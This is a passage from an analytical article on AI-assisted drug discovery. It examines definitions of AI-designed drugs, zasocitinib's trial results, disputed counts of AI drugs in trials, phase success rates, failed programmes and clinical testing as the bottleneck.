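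Under the strictest definition here, AI must have chosen the target. Rentosertib qualifies, although people narrowed the list from which the software picked TNIK. GB-0895 does not, because Generate chose a target that other companies had already tested in patients.

A second definition requires AI to have designed the molecule. Rentosertib qualifies, and so does GB-0895 if improving an existing antibody counts as design.

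Under the loosest definition, a drug is AI-assisted if its developers used AI for anything, including searching the literature or choosing hospitals for a trial. Many large drug companies now use machine learning somewhere in their research, so this definition could cover a large share of new drugs. Nobody can count them reliably, because companies don't have to disclose such uses.

Benaich counts drugs from AI-first companies, which differs from all of these definitions. His total of two matches the number of drugs whose molecules AI clearly designed, but this is partly a coincidence.

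### How zasocitinib performed in Phase 3

Whether zasocitinib counts as AI-assisted depends on the definition. It is a daily tablet for plaque psoriasis, a disease in which the immune system makes skin cells multiply too quickly and form scaly patches. The drug blocks TYK2, an enzyme that passes on several immune signals, including IL-23. Nimbus Therapeutics discovered it with Schrödinger, a company that makes software for simulating molecules. Takeda bought the programme for $4 billion up front, with up to $2 billion more if it succeeded.

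Takeda (2026) tested zasocitinib against a placebo and apremilast, an older psoriasis tablet, in two Phase 3 trials with 693 and 1,108 patients. The table gives the share of patients who reached each result after 16 weeks:

| Result | Trial | Zasocitinib | Apremilast | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear or almost clear skin | 3001 | 71.4% | 32.1% | 10.7% |
| Clear or almost clear skin | 3002 | 69.2% | 29.7% | 12.6% |
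| Completely clear skin (PASI 100) | 3001 | 33.4% | 2.9% | 0.7% |
| Completely clear skin (PASI 100) | 3002 | 25.2% | 4.3% | 1.1% |

PASI scores the area and severity of the patches, and PASI 100 means a 100% improvement. These are large differences in large trials, so the evidence for zasocitinib is much better than for rentosertib or GB-0895. In one of the trials, more than 90% of the patients who had responded well by week 40 and stayed on the drug still had that response at week 60.

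In the first 16 weeks, 3.0% of patients on zasocitinib had a serious adverse event, compared with 1.5% on apremilast and under 1% on placebo. Takeda called the drug "generally well-tolerated" and found no new safety signals, but the side effects deserve more attention than that description suggests, and regulators will want to know what explains the difference.

A third trial compared zasocitinib with deucravacitinib, an approved Bristol Myers Squibb drug that also blocks TYK2. Takeda (2026) reported in June that the trial enrolled 606 patients, none of whom received a placebo. *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data* (Stein Gold, 2026) reports that 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 13.9% on deucravacitinib. That is about one extra patient with clear skin for every four or five treated with zasocitinib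 instead of deucravacitinib.

The two drugs block the same enzyme at the same site, so the choice of target can't explain why zasocitinib did better. This makes the result more informative about the design of the molecule than a win over a placebo, which may be due mostly to the choice of target. Stein Gold, who led the trial, credits zasocitinib's greater selectivity for TYK2 and its longer blockade of IL-23. But patients took 30 mg of zasocitinib or 6 mg of deucravacitinib a day, and a higher dose of deucravacitinib might have narrowed the gap.

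The FDA has put zasocitinib under priority review, which is faster than standard review, and should decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). GB-0895 and rentosertib will still be in Phase 3 then. If the FDA approves zasocitinib, some people will almost certainly call it the first approved AI-designed drug.

### Did AI design zasocitinib?

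People chose the target, TYK2, in 2011, when genetic studies were beginning to link the enzyme to autoimmune disease. Nimbus's chairman recalls in LifeSciVC's *Takeda Acquires Nimbus’ Tyk2 Autoimmune Program* (2022) that the team scored hundreds of possible targets on criteria such as genetics, medical need and competition, and also considered where Schrödinger's software would give it an advantage.

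The hard part was blocking TYK2 without blocking its close relatives JAK1, JAK2 and JAK3, which have broader roles in the body. The four enzymes have nearly identical active sites, and the team's early molecules were only moderately selective. After Bristol Myers Squibb published evidence that a drug could switch off TYK2 by binding to a different site, which varies more between the enzymes, Nimbus moved its search to that site.

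To choose which molecules to make, the team used a method called free energy perturbation. It predicts how a small chemical change will affect a molecule's binding:

1. The software simulates the molecule in water and gradually turns one group of atoms into another, calculating the energy this takes.
2. It repeats the change with the molecule attached to the enzyme.
3. It subtracts the energy in water from the energy in the enzyme. A negative answer means that the changed molecule should bind more tightly.

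Suppose the change takes 2.0 kilocalories per mole in water and 0.6 in the enzyme. The difference of −1.4 corresponds to binding about ten times as tightly at room temperature. Repeating the calculation for JAK1, an enzyme the drug should avoid, would show whether the change also strengthens binding to it.

The team assessed more than 13,000 compounds this way, according to Extrapolations' *Selective TYK2 Inhibition*, an account published by Schrödinger. Testing them in a laboratory would have taken over five years. The researchers later tested the chosen molecule against 631 kinases, and it inhibited only one by more than half.

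Takeda's programme lead, Graham Heap, calls this AI. He says in Dermatology Times' *AI-Powered Innovation* (2024) that it let researchers design and screen far more compounds and find one that fits the enzyme well. Christopher Bunick, a Yale dermatologist and investigator in the trials, describes the molecule as "in part, AI driven in its design".

There is a reasonable case for counting zasocitinib as an AI-assisted drug. The software predicted which molecules were worth making, much as generative models and scoring programs did for rentosertib. These predictions guided chemists' daily work, and the resulting drug has performed very well. For a patient or investor who wants to know whether computers can help design better drugs, it hardly matters whether the predictions came from machine learning or physics.

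The case against counting the drug as AI-assisted is stronger if we want to know what machine learning has achieved. Free energy perturbation calculates forces between atoms from physical equations, while an AI model learns patterns from examples. Neither the chairman's history nor Schrödinger's account mentions AI. When Nimbus Therapeutics (2022) presented the molecule's structure to chemists, it credited structural biology and computational chemistry. The team may also have used some machine learning, but if so, they didn't consider it important enough to mention.

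IntuitionLabs cites zasocitinib as an example of how contested the label "AI-discovered" has become. "Computer-designed" would be more accurate, and a strict count of AI-assisted drugs should leave zasocitinib out.

Benaich's rule also excludes it, for a different reason. In LifeSciVC's *Evolving Drug Discovery* (2026), Nimbus calls itself "fundamentally a drug discovery company" and says its strategy was never to build new technologies itself. Nimbus therefore doesn't fit Air Street's definition of an AI-first company, and Takeda fits it even less.

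Still, Benaich should have mentioned zasocitinib, because it affects his claim that AI-assisted drugs are "finally" reaching late-stage trials. Takeda planned to start the drug's Phase 3 trials in 2023. If zasocitinib counts as AI-assisted, the milestone would date from about three years earlier, and the news of 2026 would be that such a drug had succeeded in Phase 3.

### Other late-stage drugs and new uses for old ones

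Relay Therapeutics' breast cancer drug zovegalisib may also count as an AI-assisted drug in late trials. Relay designed it with a platform that simulates how proteins move, though its target, PI3Kα, was already well known in cancer research. Relay started a Phase 3 trial in 2025. In an earlier trial, patients lived for a median of 11.0 months without their cancer getting worse, according to IntuitionLabs. Benaich's chart has only two programmes in Phase 3, so it must leave zovegalisib out.

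AI can also suggest a new use for an existing drug. In February 2020, researchers at BenevolentAI searched a knowledge graph, a database of links between genes, diseases and drugs, for drugs that might treat COVID-19. They proposed baricitinib, a JAK inhibitor that doctors already prescribed for rheumatoid arthritis. They thought it might calm the immune system and make it harder for the virus to enter cells.

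A Phase 3 trial of baricitinib in 1,525 patients hospitalised with COVID-19 missed its primary endpoint, which was death or needing more help to breathe. But 8% of patients on the drug died within 28 days, compared with 13% on placebo. In a later trial with more than 8,000 patients, the reduction in deaths was smaller, from 14% to 12%. The FDA approved baricitinib for hospitalised adults with COVID-19 in May 2022.

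A month earlier, the FDA had approved a film containing dexmedetomidine for agitation in people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. BioXcel Therapeutics, its developer, says AI helped it identify this use. Hospitals already used dexmedetomidine as a sedative, so this use was less surprising than the one identified for baricitinib.

These approvals are consistent with Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* (2026), which reported in July that no AI-discovered drug had won FDA approval. Chemists had discovered both drugs years earlier, and AI contributed an idea about whom to treat. But if every use of AI counts, AI-assisted drugs passed Phase 3 several years before Benaich's report.

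| Drug | Latest stage | AI chose the target? | AI designed the molecule? | AI used anywhere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rentosertib | Phase 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GB-0895 | Phase 3 | No | Yes, by improving an antibody | Yes |
| Zasocitinib | FDA review | No | Only if physics simulation counts | Disputed |
| Zovegalisib | Phase 3 | No | Only if physics simulation counts | Probably |
| Baricitinib for COVID-19 | Approved | No, it suggested the disease | No | Yes |
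| Dexmedetomidine for agitation | Approved | No, it suggested the use | No | Yes |
| ENV-294 | Phase 2b | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Probably |

Among the new drugs in Phase 3 or beyond, AI chose the target for one and designed the molecule for two. Counting physics simulations as AI raises the number of AI-designed molecules to four. There may be more, because many companies don't publish how they found their drugs. Even a full history may not show whether a drug should count as AI-discovered. Singh calls attribution "complex" because people contribute so much to many "AI-discovered" drugs.

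### The claim that 173 AI drugs are in trials

Many articles in 2026 give a much larger total of 173 AI-designed drugs in human trials, and often add that 15 to 20 would enter Phase 3 that year. Neither figure comes from a known dataset.

The articles cite different sources for the figure. Live in the Future's *173 AI-Designed Drugs Are Now in Human Trials* (2026) cites the website humAI.blog, while Hamza's *AI Drug Discovery in 2026* (2026) cites "Healthcare Discovery". IntuitionLabs attributes the figure to a trade outlet, Medspark, and warns readers not to treat it as authoritative. Kulkarni (2026) and AI Plus Info (2026) also repeat it, and Kulkarni lists a market report from Axis Intelligence among the sources. These citations could all come from a single unpublished estimate, so the figure may be less well supported than the number of citations suggests.

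Hamza's figures are also inconsistent. He divides the 173 drugs into about 94 in Phase 1, 56 in Phase 2 and 15 in Phase 3, which adds up to only 165. He first writes that 15 to 20 drugs will enter Phase 3 in 2026, and later that these are in addition to the 15 already there.

The accounts of growth also conflict. According to Medspark, the total rose from about two dozen in late 2023 to over 173 in early 2026, doubling roughly every nine months. Live in the Future reports that it doubled about every 18 months, which would put the late-2023 figure at around 64. A 2024 analysis cited by IntuitionLabs counted 67 AI drugs in development, which is close to 64, so Medspark's starting figure was probably too low or based on a narrower definition.

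Other errors suggest that these articles are unreliable. The merger of Recursion and Exscientia closed in November 2024, but Live in the Future dates it to July 2025 and Hamza to May 2026. Live in the Future also gives rentosertib an advantage of 160 mL over placebo, but the published difference was 118.7 mL. It predicts 26 approvals by multiplying 173, a number of unknown origin, by an assumed success rate of 15%.

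IntuitionLabs summarises a better-documented count, from an analysis presented at the 2026 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology. The analysis found 117 "AI-enabled" drugs from 63 companies that had entered human trials. Of these, 60 had completed Phase 1 but only eight Phase 2. The count still mixes drugs that AI designed with drugs in which AI played a smaller part.

The figure of eight makes it hard to believe that 15 to 20 drugs entered Phase 3 in 2026. Most of them would have had to skip Phase 2 entirely, as GB-0895 did, or skip part of it, as rentosertib did. Other evidence also suggests a small number. IQVIA (2026), a health data company that counts only programmes with verified AI involvement, found too few moving on from Phase 3 to analyse. In *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (July 2026), Bilodeau wrote that few AI drugs had reached clinical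 trials at all. Companies register their Phase 3 trials publicly, so anyone with a list of 15 to 20 drugs could easily prove the claim by publishing it.

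## Do AI-assisted drugs succeed more often or reach patients sooner?

AI-assisted drugs probably pass Phase 1 more often than other drugs, but there is no good evidence that they do better in Phase 2, when researchers usually find out whether a drug helps patients. Too few have finished Phase 3 for a comparison. AI has helped some companies reach human trials a year or more sooner, but the trials take most of the development time and haven't become faster. By December 2026, the FDA had not approved any AI-discovered drug.

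### Success rates by phase

Jayatunga and colleagues published the best-known count in 2024. They searched the pipelines of more than 100 "AI-native" biotech companies and found 75 drugs that had entered human trials since 2015, most of which had no results yet. Among those with results, 21 of 24 succeeded in Phase 1 and 4 of 10 in Phase 2, according to the review *The Omics-Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost-Effective Precision Medicine*.

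IQVIA made a better-designed comparison in 2026, between AI-enabled programmes at small drug companies and other programmes at companies of the same kind and size. Over the latest three years, 75% of the AI-enabled programmes succeeded in Phase 1, which IQVIA calls a substantial advantage. In Phase 2, they did about as well as the comparison group.

IQVIA's public summary doesn't give the comparison group's success rate or the number of programmes, though it describes the AI-enabled group as relatively small. Readers therefore can't tell how large the advantage was or whether chance could explain it.

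The table also includes two sets of industry-wide figures. One comes from an analysis by the data company PitchBook, reported in BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*, and the other from the FDA, as quoted in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI drugs, Jayatunga and colleagues | 21 of 24 (88%) | 4 of 10 (40%) | No figure |
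| AI-enabled programmes at small companies, IQVIA | 75% | Similar to comparison group | Too few to analyse |
| All drugs, PitchBook | 40–65% | 29% | No figure |
| All drugs, FDA | About 70% | About 33% | 25–30% |

Industry figures differ so much that the choice of benchmark can change the conclusion. A Phase 2 success rate of 40% for AI-assisted drugs looks like an advantage when compared with PitchBook's industry figure of 29%. But the review *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* gives a historical average of about 40%, which would mean there is no advantage.

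Ten drugs are too few to show whether AI drugs succeed more often in Phase 2. If their true success rate were 29%, ten drugs would still produce four or more successes about a third of the time. Chance is a much poorer explanation for the Phase 1 result. Even with a true rate of 65%, 21 or more of 24 drugs would succeed only about 1% of the time. The Phase 1 advantage therefore needs another explanation, either that AI makes better molecules or that the two groups of drugs weren't comparable.

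The larger 2026 count that IntuitionLabs cites, from the American Society of Clinical Oncology meeting, gives the number of drugs that completed each phase. It doesn't measure how often drugs succeed, because many of the drugs that hadn't completed a phase could still have been in trials, and a drug can complete a trial without succeeding in it.

### Why passing Phase 1 says little about whether a drug works

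Phase 1 mainly tests properties of the molecule, such as its safety and how the body absorbs and removes it, as the review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains. Success in Phase 2 also depends on the target, because a safe molecule that blocks its intended protein will still fail if blocking that protein doesn't help patients.

If AI had become good at designing molecules but not at choosing targets, we would therefore expect strong results in Phase 1 and ordinary results in Phase 2. Better targets should make the most difference in Phase 2, so PitchBook's suggestion that better target selection might explain the Phase 1 results seems unlikely.

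AI companies may also have been taking on easier projects. Bender and colleagues, cited in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, note that most AI-derived programmes use established biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. In IQVIA's data, too, the largest group of programmes used AI to design a molecule, typically for a known target. For example, tezepelumab had already shown that blocking TSLP is fairly safe, so Generate was less likely to encounter an unexpected safety problem with GB-0895 in Phase 1 than a company with a new target would be. A fair comparison would match AI drugs with other drugs whose targets were equally well understood.

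Jayatunga and colleagues also counted old drugs for which AI had suggested a new use. Doctors may already know such a drug's side effects from years of use, which makes it less likely to fail in Phase 1 whether or not AI was involved.

Companies' finances can affect the figures too, because each company decides whether its drug moves on to the next phase. A company with plenty of money and only one promising drug has a strong reason to continue, even with mediocre results. Venture capitalists have put more than $40 billion into AI drug companies this decade, according to the Axios article *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026). IQVIA partly accounts for this by comparing companies of similar size, but companies of the same size can have very different amounts of money.

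IQVIA makes a good argument that the Phase 1 advantage still matters. If AI only helped weak drugs get through Phase 1, the Phase 2 success rate would fall, and it hasn't. Suppose 100 drugs enter Phase 1. If 50% pass and 30% of those pass Phase 2, 15 drugs are left. If 75% pass Phase 1 and the Phase 2 rate stays at 30%, 22 or 23 are left. AI could therefore increase the number of successful drugs without improving the Phase 2 success rate.

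But this depends on the Phase 1 advantage being real and the Phase 2 rate holding up as more results come in. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* concludes that AI-assisted compounds and conventional drugs have progressed through trials at similar rates. Primack and Rychlewski report that a 2026 paper in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* called AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited". It found that AI had become good at identifying drug candidates, but that the candidates still faced the usual difficulty of proving in Phase 2 that they work.

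### Drugs that companies dropped

Several of the best-known AI drug companies have had failures. The June 2026 review *AI in Drug Discovery* describes those of Exscientia's cancer drug, BenevolentAI's lead drug and REC-994, and Bilodeau describes that of VRG50635.

| Drug | Developer | Disease | Outcome and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| REC-994 | Recursion | Abnormal blood vessels in the brain | Limited efficacy |
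| A2A antagonist | Exscientia | Cancer | Stopped after a competitor's data suggested it would have little effect |
| Lead drug | BenevolentAI | Eczema | Did not work; the company cut 30% of its staff |
| VRG50635 | Verge Genomics | ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement | Did not get past an early trial; reason unconfirmed |
| DSP-1181 | Exscientia and Sumitomo | Obsessive-compulsive disorder | Dropped after Phase 1 despite good safety results; reason unconfirmed |

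At least three of these failures were about whether the drug worked, not whether it was safe. Exscientia ended its programme because of another company's results. If blocking A2A does little for patients, using AI to design a better molecule to block it won't help.

Only about 7.9% of drugs that enter Phase 1 eventually win approval, according to the review *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier*, so any group of companies with dozens of drugs in trials will have many failures. The failures above therefore don't show that AI-assisted drugs do worse than others, but they are evidence against the claim that AI can reliably predict which drugs will work in people.

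DSP-1181 also shows why success rates can differ between analyses. It did well on safety in Phase 1 but did not move on to Phase 2, so whether it counts as a success depends on whether researchers measure if the trial achieved its aims or if the drug advanced. Rentosertib could cause similar confusion in Phase 2. The primary endpoint it met was safety, so counting it as a success would be little evidence that it helps people with lung fibrosis.

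Sometimes a company drops one use of a drug and continues with another. Recursion reported positive early results for REC-4881 in familial adenomatous polyposis, an inherited condition that causes many polyps in the bowel. But it gave the drug lower priority for diseases involving changes in the genes *APC* or *AXIN1*, according to IntuitionLabs. Recursion described this as a portfolio decision, so we can't count it as a failed trial.

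### The odds for GB-0895 and rentosertib

We can use the industry's success rates to estimate how likely it is that at least one of Benaich's two Phase 3 drugs will succeed. Let p be the chance that a drug in Phase 3 succeeds. Each drug then fails with probability 1 − p. The drugs have different targets, diseases and developers, so it's reasonable to treat their results as independent, which makes the chance that both fail (1 − p)². The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

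1 − (1 − p)²

This gives 1 − 0.75² ≈ 44% at the low end of the FDA's range (p = 0.25) and 51% at the high end (p = 0.30).

The FDA's range may be too low. To win approval, a drug has to pass Phase 1, Phase 2, Phase 3 and the regulator's review. If 7.9% of drugs do so, and PitchBook's industry rates of 40–65% for Phase 1 and 29% for Phase 2 hold, then a drug that enters Phase 3 has a 42–68% chance of approval. The low end is 0.079 / (0.65 × 0.29) = 0.42. This is only a rough check, because the figures come from different sources and probably cover different sets of drugs.

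| Chance of success for each drug (p) | At least one succeeds | Both succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 44% | 6% |
| 30% | 51% | 9% |
| 42% | 66% | 18% |
| 68% | 90% | 46% |

No published average fits these two drugs well, because neither went through a full Phase 2. GB-0895 has a proven target, so its chances should be better than average, while rentosertib's unproven target probably makes its chances worse. If we guess 60% for GB-0895 and 20% for rentosertib, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (0.4 × 0.8) = 68%.

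All of these calculations assume that AI makes no difference to a drug's chances in Phase 3, and they still give a good chance of at least one success. If GB-0895 or rentosertib succeeds, the result will therefore be weak evidence that AI-assisted drugs succeed more often than others, though it will matter a great deal to patients. Researchers would need results from many more drugs to show a higher success rate.

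### Time saved before and during trials

The best evidence that AI saves time comes from the work before human trials. Across 22 drug candidates, Insilico took 12 to 18 months to go from starting a project to having a drug ready for preclinical development. The usual time is two and a half to four years, according to BioSpace, so Insilico saved one to three years per drug.

The comparison probably overstates the time AI saves somewhat, because all 22 projects produced a candidate. It leaves out the time Insilico spent on projects it abandoned and the years it spent building its software. The estimated saving also depends on the usual time for preclinical discovery, which the review *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* puts at four to five years.

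*Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* puts the whole process, from choosing a target to approval, at 10 to 15 years, with a median of 8.3 years in clinical trials. Saving one to three years at the start would shorten the process by 7% to 30%. That would help, especially for people with a deadly disease like IPF, but it's much less than we might expect from hearing that AI cut one stage of drug development from four years to one.

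Rentosertib is a good example of how the time adds up:

| Stage | Date or length |
|---|---|
| From choosing the target to choosing the drug | About 18 months |
| Start of Phase 1 | 2021 |
| First patient dosed in Phase 3 | September 2026 |
| Main Phase 3 results expected | October 2029 |

The last date is the estimate in the US trial registry, as reported by AIAIAI.FYI. If it is correct, rentosertib will have spent about eight years in human trials, close to the median for ordinary drugs, before a regulator can consider the results. One of the trial's lead investigators expects approval three to four years after the start of Phase 3, if all goes well. To win approval even within four years, Insilico would have to analyse the results, apply for approval and get through the review in less than a year.

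Generate probably saved a year or more on GB-0895 by skipping Phase 2, but it could skip that phase mainly because of tezepelumab's success rather than AI.

Drug development has slowed across the industry. IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that trials took longer in 2025 and that the average gap between one trial and the next grew by three months. Total development time matched the longest of the past decade, and slow patient enrolment was one of the main causes. These figures show that AI hasn't yet shortened development for the industry as a whole. Most of the drugs owed little to AI, though, so the figures aren't evidence that AI-assisted drugs are slow.

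### Approvals by December 2026

No drug that AI discovered or designed had full FDA approval as of October 2026, according to the tracker AIAIAI.FYI. When the tracker was last checked, on 18 November, all its leading candidates were still in trials or under review, and no FDA decision on them was expected before 2027. This count excludes the new uses that AI suggested for baricitinib and dexmedetomidine.

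Zasocitinib is the closest to approval, and both the FDA and European regulators are reviewing it. Peter Tummino, who leads research at Nimbus, the company that discovered it, told the trade outlet PharmaVoice that "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use." Nimbus identified the compound in 2020. If the FDA approves it in March 2027, it will have taken about seven years to reach the market, even with a computer-designed molecule, a well-understood target and excellent trial results.

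### Why testing is the bottleneck

AI can now propose new drugs much faster than anyone can test them. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts this with mathematics, where a computer can often check a candidate solution as soon as an AI system produces it, at almost no cost. The system can therefore try many ideas, keep the ones that score well and build on them. In biology and medicine, each test is slow and expensive, and often gives only part of the answer.

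Rentosertib's Phase 2a trial didn't settle whether the drug works, so Insilico can't tell its software whether TNIK was a good choice of target. That makes it hard to use the trial to improve the next choice. Even a clear failure can be hard to learn from, because the fault could lie with the target, the molecule, the dose or the choice of patients. In mathematics, by contrast, a mathematician can tell an AI system which step of its proof fails.

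Other sciences have a milder version of the problem. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combined a survey of more than 600 scientists with data on how people use Google's Gemini models. The scientists said AI saved them almost seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. But they also said they had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and spent a lot of time checking AI's output. As analysis and coding became faster, experiments and validation became the bottleneck.

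This fits Zitnik's account, but Google ran the survey and sells the AI models it covers, and people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them. The survey also covers science in general, so it doesn't show how much of the delay in drug development is due to testing. The length of clinical trials is better evidence of that.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) adds that scientists are unlikely to pay for an expensive test unless they have good reason to expect a useful result. Someone must therefore choose which of AI's many proposals to test, and a poor choice can waste years. Better predictions of which drugs will work are valuable even if trials never get faster. If 60% of drugs passed Phase 2 instead of 30%, companies would need half as many Phase 2 trials for each success.

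Some biotechnology investors expect the bottleneck to get worse before it gets better. In *The Power of the Gatekeeper*, Pearlman (2026) compares Phase 2 to a single-lane toll booth, where a faster car doesn't get through any sooner. He draws on an essay by Bruce Booth, a venture capitalist who believes in AI for biology but worries that an abundance of new drug candidates will make the industry less productive. If companies bring twice as many drugs to Phase 2 and the same share succeed, they will get twice as many new medicines but also pay for twice as many failures. They will also compete for the same patients and hospitals, which could slow every trial.

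AI could help with the trials, but so far its role seems modest. Bijan Salehizadeh of NaviMed Capital told Primack and Rychlewski that he expects companies to use it mostly for statistics and writing documents for the FDA. He doubts it will do much for the larger job of setting up a trial at hundreds of sites, enrolling patients and monitoring the data. Robert Nelsen of Arch Venture Partners is more optimistic. He thinks AI will transform the industry once companies have much more data on cells and populations, but he wants regulatory reform so that drugs can move faster.

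More data might help companies choose better targets, which is the improvement AI-assisted drugs most need. But the chemist and writer Derek Lowe, also quoted in the article, doubts that existing cell data are clean enough to train such models and isn't sure anyone can clean them up. If he is right, companies will have to run new experiments to get the data, which will also take time.
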